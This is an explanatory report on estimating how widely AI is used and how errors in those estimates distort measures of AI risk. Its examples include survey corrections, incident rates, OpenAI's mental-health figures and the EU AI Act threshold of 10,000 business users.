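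Agreement between estimates is stronger evidence when researchers collected the data in different ways. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares a European survey of workers with the share of enterprises using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country, and finds a correlation of 0.86. Workers and firms answered separately, so this is good evidence that both surveys rank industries and countries correctly, but not that either measures the level of AI use accurately.

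### Models with a bias term for each source

Latent-variable models treat the true rate as a hidden quantity and each source as an imperfect reading of it:

reading = true rate + bias of the source + random error

The model estimates all of these at once, using data from many places or years. But the readings alone can't determine the biases, because adding 5 points to every true rate and subtracting 5 from every source's bias would produce exactly the same data. So the model needs an anchor, such as a random survey whose bias the monitor assumes is close to zero.

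It is hard to find an independent measure to anchor the estimates. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) studies six measures of how exposed occupations are to AI. Four of them are ratings by different language models, which applied the same rubric to task descriptions in the O\*NET database. One of the paper's checks uses no language model, but it comes from other parts of O\*NET, so an error in that database could affect both the check and the ratings. A more independent check is the rate of AI use that workers in 333 occupations reported.

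Alexander, Polimis and Zagheni (2020), in *Combining social media and survey data to nowcast migrant stocks*, use such a model to estimate the current share of migrants in each US state and age group. The American Community Survey, a large official survey, is representative but slow. Facebook's advertising system gives advertisers immediate counts of the users in a given group, but Facebook's users aren't a representative sample.

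The researchers first estimated Facebook's bias by relating its January 2017 counts to the 2016 survey, with an adjustment for each age group and state. They applied the same correction to later counts. The full model included only sampling error for the survey data, but it added two more error terms for the Facebook data, one for the imperfect correction and one for changes in how Facebook calculates its counts. The estimates are therefore closer to the survey where the two sources conflict. They also draw on survey trends since 2001 and on patterns in other states.

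To test it, they predicted the 2017 survey results without using them. These are the typical errors, in percentage points of the population group:

| Male migrants from | Corrected Facebook data only | Survey trends only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.21 | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| India | 0.584 | 0.453 | 0.356 |
| Germany | 1.42 | 0.263 | 0.261 |

The combination was the most accurate every time, but adding Facebook data reduced the survey model's error by 21 percent for India and by less than 3 percent for the other two. Most of the accuracy came from 16 years of good survey data, which no country has for AI use.

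Alexander and colleagues assume that Facebook's bias stays constant, but acknowledge that it probably doesn't. The assumption is weaker for AI, because a popular new app can change in weeks how much use the telemetry misses. Applying a bias estimate from one country to another is also risky. A model fitted to the telemetry's bias in Europe, where most people have computers, would probably correct too little in a country where most people have only phones.

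### Correcting many predictions with a few interviews

Prediction-powered inference starts from a model that predicts AI use for individuals. The monitor applies the model to a large file of people whose AI use is unknown, such as census records, and also to a small random survey that asked about it:

estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (answer − prediction) in the survey

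Suppose predicted AI use averages 14 percent in the census file and 15 percent among 800 respondents, of whom 18 percent actually use AI. The estimate is 14 + (18 − 15) = 17 percent. The sample included slightly too many people of the kind who use AI, so the formula lowers its 18 percent to 17. If every prediction were 10 points lower, the estimate would still be 4 + (18 − 5) = 17 percent.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that prediction-powered inference is an old method from survey statistics under a new name, and that it remains valid even when the predictions are poor. It still depends on good interviews, because if chatbot users are more likely to answer the survey, the correction will carry that bias into the estimate.

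Good predictions make the result more precise. If the model explains a share R² of the variation between individuals, a survey of *n* people becomes about as precise as one of *n* / (1 − R²). An R² of 0.10 has the same effect as interviewing 11 percent more people, and an R² of 0.40 the same effect as interviewing 67 percent more. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys about opinions and health. Models trained on survey data gave gains of about 7 to 12 percent, and language models that imitated respondents gave smaller ones.

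The gain for AI use would probably be similar. Pew's rates of chatbot use by age, combined with approximate US population shares, imply that age alone explains about 11 percent of the variation between individuals. For a survey of 800 people, that would add about as much precision as 100 extra interviews, which is useful when predictions are nearly free but far from enough to replace the survey.

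A poor predictor can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a tuning weight between 0 and 1 that limits how much the predictions count. In the example, the difference between the two average predictions lowers the survey result by 1 point at full weight. A weight of 0.5 would lower it by half a point, to 17.5 percent.

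Sometimes the random survey did not ask about AI but recorded age, education and other characteristics that also appear in the telemetry. *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (2020) reviews ways to combine the survey with the telemetry. Inverse probability weighting estimates how likely each type of person is to appear in the telemetry and gives the less likely types more weight. Mass imputation uses the telemetry to predict AI use for everyone in the random survey. Doubly robust methods combine both approaches and are valid if either model is correct.

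For example, suppose 60 percent of the people in the logs are graduates, and 40 percent of those graduates use AI, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The raw estimate is 28 percent. If the random survey shows that only 20 percent of the population are graduates, the adjusted estimate is 16 percent. Like poststratification, this assumes that people of the same type are equally likely to use AI, whether or not they are in the logs. If the logs cover only computers, weighting can't correct for the absence of phone-only users, because the logs contain none of them.

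### What a small random survey is worth

In the invented country, the monitor could spend money on more telemetry or on interviews. These are the typical errors, allowing for the shared error and counting only sampling error for the survey:

| Evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Telemetry and income regression | 4.7 points |
| The same, with ten times as many telemetry records | 4.7 points |
| Telemetry, regression and 200 interviews | 3.0 points |
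| Telemetry, regression and 400 interviews | 2.4 points |
| Telemetry, regression and 800 interviews | 1.8 points |

More records don't help, because almost all of the telemetry's error is bias.

Official counts of Covid vaccinations gave researchers a rare chance to check survey estimates. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and by May 2021 its estimate of the share of vaccinated adults was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An online panel of about 1,000 people, run by Axios and Ipsos, was off by 4.2 points. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been.

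*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, argues that no single number can capture a survey's quality, and that a large biased survey can still be good for tracking trends or deciding where to send resources. This holds better for comparing places than for tracking trends. The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Its ranking of states agreed only weakly with the official one in March but fairly well by May. Anyone monitoring AI use in a country without official data needs to know the level first, and the small panel was clearly better at estimating levels.

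Small surveys have biases too. The Axios-Ipsos panel recruited people by mail and gave tablets to those without internet access, and its estimate was still off by 4 points. If the phone survey in the invented country could be off by that much, the pooled estimate falls to about 15 percent, with an error of 3.2 points. Ten times as many interviews would lower the error only to 3.1, so the money would be better spent persuading more of the original sample to answer.

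Gallup's survey may soon provide this kind of evidence for many countries that lack it. The 2026 World Poll asks about AI in more than 140 countries (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Gallup tested the questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. An abstract definition of AI confused them, so the final version lists common uses and names tools familiar in each country. It also asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the questions on use for those who haven't. In the US worker survey, that sequence lowered measured use, so Gallup's figures may be somewhat low. Microsoft is Gallup's partner in the project and could use the results to estimate the bias in its telemetry for each country.

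### Reporting the result

A pooled estimate should be published with a definition of the quantity it estimates, a range, the assumptions behind the range, and the dates of the data. For the invented country, the monitor could write that about 17 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in June, with a 95 percent range of 14 to 21 percent if the phone survey is unbiased, and 9 to 22 percent if the survey could be off by 4 points. The wider range is safer to publish. Anyone who later uses the figure, for example as the total for calibrating county estimates, should carry the range through their calculations, as multiple imputation does with the uncertainty in filled-in values.

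Readers also need each source's estimate, its conversion and its bias range, so that someone who disagrees about the telemetry can change one number and recompute the combined estimate. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) offers a checklist for studies that use AI-generated measurements, which includes how researchers chose the validation sample, how large it was, and when and how they collected its labels. The same items apply to a survey used to correct telemetry.

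Sometimes it is better not to pool estimates. Murugan and colleagues separately analyzed country data on Claude (114 countries), ChatGPT (88) and Microsoft's measure (106). These sources measure different things, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into another. A finding that holds in all three is more convincing than one from a blend, though the three may still share blind spots.

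## How an error about use becomes an error about risk

A monitor who has settled on a figure for AI use will usually want to multiply or divide something by it. Most estimates of harm come down to four terms:

expected harm = users × use per user × harm per use × severity

In an invented country, 100 million people each have 50 conversations with AI in a year. If about one conversation in 8 million leads to an incident, such as a wrong drug dose, the country will have about 620 incidents. At an average cost of $20,000 each, the harm totals $12.4 million.

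Multiplying the first two terms gives the exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could occur. In this example, the exposure is 5 billion conversations. The methods for estimating AI use supply only this part of the equation.

| Term | Where a monitor can get it |
|---|---|
| Users | Surveys, small-area models, device logs, imputation |
| Use per user | Surveys that ask about days or hours, website visits per visitor, spending per employee |
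| Users × use per user | AI companies' conversation counts, tokens, compute |
| Harm per use | Recorded incidents divided by exposure |
| Severity | Insurance claims, medical records, court cases |

The monitor uses exposure twice, dividing by it to get the harm per use and then multiplying by it to predict harm somewhere else.

### An error that cancels at home

Suppose the monitor counts only 62 million of the country's 100 million users, because the device logs miss people who use AI only on their phones. Dividing 620 incidents by 62 million gives a rate of 10 per million users, when the true rate is 6.2.

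Within the country, this does not change the total, because 62 million users at 10 per million gives 620 again. Any other user count, multiplied by the rate calculated from it, would also give 620.

The trouble starts when the monitor applies the rate to a neighboring country with 30 million users and no incident records. The prediction is 300 incidents, when the true rate would give 186. In general,

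predicted incidents ÷ true incidents = share of users counted in the new country ÷ share counted in the old one

The count of 30 million users in the neighboring country was correct, so the ratio is 1 / 0.62, or 1.6. If the monitor had used the same logs there and again counted 62 percent of users, it would have predicted 18.6 million × 10 per million, or 186, which is correct. If phones are more common there and the logs cover only 30 percent of users, the prediction drops to 90. Improving the user count in only one of two countries can therefore make the prediction worse.

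Undercounting users also distorts comparisons over time and between countries. If better logs raise the share of users counted from 62 to 80 percent, the measured rate falls from 10 to 7.75 per million even though AI is no safer. Before that improvement, a country with an accurately measured rate of 8 would look safer than the first country, whose true rate is 6.2.

Applying the same rate per user to both countries also assumes that their users use AI equally heavily. If the neighbor's users average 25 conversations a year instead of 50, and harm grows in proportion to the number of conversations, then 186 is also too high and should be 93.

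For common incidents, the error in the user count usually matters more than chance. A count of 620 incidents would vary by chance by about 25, or 4 percent, from year to year, while the monitor missed 38 percent of users. For six deaths, chance variation would be about 40 percent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that severe harms need much more exposure before a rate is meaningful, and that showing a difference in safety between self-driving cars and human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles.

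Self-driving cars have a natural unit of exposure, the mile. One study that Lin and colleagues discuss could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers over 7.14 million miles because Waymo had logged the mileage. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be the number of conversations by country and topic, but Anthropic doesn't publish even its total number of conversations.

### What each method does to the estimate of risk

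The sizes here come from the comparisons and worked examples in earlier sections, so they are rough guides rather than general error rates.

| Method | Direction and rough size of the error | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks and changed questions | Either way; new wording raised the US business figure by about 70 percent, mostly without new use | AI use has surged, or AI has suddenly become safer |
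| Small-area estimation | Toward the average; 19 percent for a county whose true rate was 30 | There are no hot spots |
| Device logs | Often too low, in the US perhaps by up to half; too high in the poorest countries | The use that logs can't see carries no risk |
| Website traffic | Too low where people use apps, far too low in China; too high in small states that relay foreign traffic | Chinese chatbots cause many incidents per visit |
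| AI companies' records | Claude's share of AI traffic varies nearly threefold between countries | Countries that prefer a rival product have little exposure |
| Compute and tokens | Too high where data centers stand; the US has 72 percent of compute and about 7 percent of users | Exposure is greatest where the chips are |
| Imputation | Two or three times too high for a poorly connected country, too low for some others | A country without recorded incidents is safe |
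| Proxies such as spending and job postings | Too high for firms keen on technology, too low for AI inside bought software | Sectors that buy AI ready-made have little exposure |

A changed survey question affects the incident rate as well as the trend in AI use. If 200 incidents occur each year among AI-using firms, and the new wording raises the count of those firms from 100,000 to 170,000, the rate falls from 2 per thousand firms to about 1.2. A minister could credit a safety campaign with this 40 percent fall, even though the new wording caused it.

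Shrinkage can make a place look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose a college county has 30,000 AI users, a small-area model estimates 19,000, and one user in a thousand loses money each year by following a chatbot's advice. A monitor who multiplies the estimate by that rate will expect 19 cases instead of 30 and miss the hot spot. A monitor who divides the 30 actual cases by 19,000 will get about 1.6 times the true rate, and may look for a fault in the county's chatbots.

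Telemetry can capture nearly all AI use and still miss a lot of harm. Someone who wants to write malicious software has a reason to run an open-weight model privately, where telemetry doesn't record it. If 1 percent of use were private and each private use were 20 times as likely to cause harm as other use, private use would account for about 17 percent of all harm. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

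Estimates based on compute misplace exposure the most. A safety institute that expected 1,000 incidents worldwide would assign 720 to the United States if it allocated them by each country's share of compute, but about 70 if it allocated them by share of users.

Imputing use is most misleading when the country has no incident records either. Suppose a regional average gives a poor country 500,000 AI users, and the databases list no incidents there. At the first country's true rate, the monitor would expect three incidents, and the chance of seeing none would be under 5 percent, so the country looks safer than the others. But if the regional average is three times too high, the monitor should expect only one incident, and the chance of seeing none is about 37 percent. It is also possible that nobody is recording incidents there, and pooling several estimates of use, as in the previous section,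 would not fix that.

### Who reports the incidents

What a monitor actually has is a count of recorded incidents, which adds another term:

recorded incidents = users × use per user × harm per use × share of incidents recorded

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars in California to test how much the last term matters. Companies testing these cars there must report collisions within ten days and the miles driven each year. The paper compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news coverage. The database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12.

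The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. In this case, news-based counts were nearly useless for telling when collisions were becoming more common.

The number of incidents was flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the growth in driving accounts for the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the downward trend in the rate was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.27). The counts also come from news reports, so declining interest among journalists would produce the same trend.

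Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers estimated exposure by counting the GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs and halving each bookmark's weight every two years. They found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high. The result held when they changed how fast the bookmarks lost weight, but that doesn't test whether bookmarks track use. A fraudster has little reason to bookmark a program publicly. If use grew much faster than bookmarks, measured risk would have risen even if each use had become no more dangerous.

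Reporting also varies by place. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, warns that incident databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Poor reporting and poor usage data often go together, and the two errors can cancel out when incidents are divided by users. If a country records 62 percent of its incidents and counts 62 percent of its users, its rate of incidents per user will be correct, but its incident total will be 38 percent too low.

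*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates a global rate of AI incidents per unit of use. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI being insurable. The paper combines incidents, lawsuits and companies' enforcement reports into one index, and user counts, messages, tokens and business spending into another. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

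The size of the fall depends on what counts as use. Leaving out any one of the nine series puts the 2025 ratio between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. Dividing publicly reported incidents by business spending on AI models alone gives 9 percent. But when Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation actions with the number of messages on ChatGPT, the ratio fell by 12.5 percent in the one year with data for both. This is the only pair of series from a single company.

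All of these measures have flaws. Moderation actions rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse, so the real improvement may be larger than 12.5 percent. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the news covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the fall in the main index. But this would explain the whole fall only if the share of incidents recorded had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level in two years. Some real improvement per use therefore seems likely, but the 80 percent figure is a poor estimate of its size.

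### When one supplier fails

An adoption rate doesn't show how many suppliers the adopting firms rely on. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 AI-using firms. In Country A, ten suppliers serve 100 firms each, and in Country B, a single supplier serves all 1,000. If every supplier has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that stops its customers' work, the expected number of firms stopped is ten a year in both countries.

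Country A has a failure about one year in ten, which stops 100 firms, and most of them can switch to another supplier. Country B has a failure one year in 100, which stops everything. If a stopped firm loses $10,000 when it can switch and $50,000 when it can't, Country B's expected loss is $500,000 a year, five times Country A's. The first three terms of the equation are the same in both countries, so the whole difference comes from severity, which rises with the number of firms that fail together.

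Real concentration is closer to Country B's. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments of the large models behind chatbots and agents. They also argue that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew their cover and firms stopped adopting AI. This scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why multiplying users by an average loss can miss most of the harm.

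A monitor can ask which model each firm's product runs on, as some financial supervisors try to do. Counting brands isn't enough, because ten products may all run on one model.

### Rare uses that cause most of the harm

An average rate can also fall while the harm stays the same. Suppose people in a country have 100 million conversations with chatbots in a year, with these invented risks:

| Kind of conversation | Number | Chance of an incident | Cost of an incident | Expected harm |
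|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 99 million | 1 in 10 million | $1,000 | $9,900 |
| Drug doses | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |

The average is 1.1 incidents per million conversations. If everyday use doubles, the harm rises slightly, but the average falls to 0.6, so chatbots in the country seem almost twice as safe. If the number of conversations about drug doses doubles instead, replacing everyday questions, total use doesn't change but the harm doubles to $10 million.

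This could explain part of the 80 percent fall that Trout and colleagues found, since most of their usage measures cover consumer products. Lin and colleagues warn of a similar problem with self-driving cars, where any comparison has to account for geography, road type and driving conditions. A million miles on dry suburban roads isn't the same exposure as a million miles in rainy city traffic.

The remedy is a separate denominator for each high-stakes use, but those are the hardest to get. Because Anthropic hides rare tasks, a small country's data could omit conversations about drug doses but include everyday questions.

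### ChatGPT and mental-health emergencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives rare figures on how often its users show signs of a crisis. It reports that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

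Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied that figure by the share of users in each group and got about 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

A health ministry would want the figure for its own country. Sam Altman put India's weekly ChatGPT users at 100 million in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026). There seems to be no other count, so suppose a monitor had estimated 62 million from website traffic, missing people who use the app.

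| Signs in a given week | Share of users | With 100 million users | With a hypothetical 62 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 43,400 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 93,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 150,000 | 93,000 |

The error doesn't cancel here, even within one country, because the share comes from OpenAI's worldwide records and the user count comes from a different source. A ministry planning crisis lines from the lower count would underestimate the number of people with suicidal thoughts each week by 57,000.

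The user count must also be based on the same definition of a user as the share. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of six countries, 22 percent of people had used ChatGPT in the past week, while 34 percent had used some generative AI. Applying OpenAI's shares to everyone who uses generative AI would raise the totals by about half, and would assume that people who use other chatbots show the same signs as often. The three rows can't be added together either, because some people fall into more than one group. At the higher user count, between 150,000 and 370,000 people fall into at least one. A ministry also can't multiply the weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly one, because many of the same people will appear week after week.

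Even with a perfect user count, the shares are uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms, but doesn't give the rate. If its software wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 users, and OpenAI had not corrected for this, about 30,000 of the 70,000 Indians in the first row would be false alarms. That is slightly more than the 26,600 the monitor missed by undercounting users. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Altman credited students with much of the growth in India, so users there may also differ from the world's.

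OpenAI also published shares of messages, which can give a different answer. About 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If Indians sent half as many messages per person as the average user, the share of messages would imply half as many such messages per user, while the share of users would still give 70,000 people. For psychosis, the share of users seems better, because most of these people would presumably be ill whether or not they used a chatbot. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different because it can't exist without use and may well grow with it.

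These counts of people in distress measure exposure. Estimating expected harm also requires the chance that ChatGPT responds badly and the damage a bad response does. OpenAI estimated that an update had led to 65 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms. If that is right, harm from ChatGPT's replies could have fallen by more than half while the number of people in the table stayed the same.

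### The legal line at 10,000 business users

User counts also matter legally in the EU. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's main law on AI, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

Two of the seven criteria that the annex requires the Commission to consider are about users. One is whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once the provider has "made available" the model to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments to the Act came into force in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's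 *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they left both criteria unchanged.

Crossing the line doesn't classify a model automatically. It creates a presumption about one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others. But a presumption can decide a close case, and it turns on a count that may be wrong. These are the chances of landing on the wrong side of 10,000, assuming that the count is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve:

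| True number of business users | Count typically off by 10% | Count typically off by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1% | 20% |
| 9,500 | 30% | 43% |
| 12,500 | 2% | 25% |
| 20,000 | almost none | 5% |

A leading chatbot model surely has far more than 20,000 business users, so the problem mainly affects less popular models. For those models, consistent bias in the estimates is worse than random scatter. If a regulator's source always misses 38 percent of businesses, every estimate for a model with 12,500 business users will be 7,750.

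The wording of the criterion allows larger disagreements. A cloud platform with 15,000 business customers may offer hundreds of models. If "made available" means that customers could use a model, all of them pass the threshold, including some that nobody has tried. If it means that customers actually use the model, most would probably fall short.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research center, propose measuring actual use by a model's reach, the number of people who interact with it directly. Each month, companies offering a model would report how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or an API. They argue that the minimum should be above one, so that people who try a model once don't count. Regulators would then add up the reports for each model.

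They reject most outside methods for this purpose. Surveys fail because the Act applies to models, not to products such as ChatGPT, and people rarely know which version of a model they are using. They consider downloads, GitHub bookmarks and search volumes too loosely related to actual usage, and that weak link is also a reason to doubt the deepfake estimate above.

Company reports can also miss users. A single customer of a software interface may be a business with a million users of its own. Röttger and colleagues would have that business report its users too, but they would excuse small providers, probably those with fewer than a few thousand users. If 10,000 small firms each ran the same open-weight model on their own servers for 20 employees, the model would have 200,000 users and no firm would have to report them. The firms might not count as "registered" with anyone either.

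Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users, far above the threshold of 10,000 businesses in Annex XIII, because they are concerned with slow effects on society, such as a political bias repeated across millions of conversations. The two figures are hard to compare because one counts users and the other counts businesses, and a business may have one user or 100,000. The researchers argue that regulators would need a trial period of reporting before setting a threshold, because nobody yet knows how users are spread across models.

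The Commission could formally request user counts from model providers, along with the definition each company used, instead of relying on outside estimates. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

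A wrong classification changes what a company must do. Foo (2025) reports in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* that providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. If an undercount keeps a widely used model out of the stricter group, its provider does not have to report serious incidents, and the Commission loses some of the data it would need to notice the mistake.
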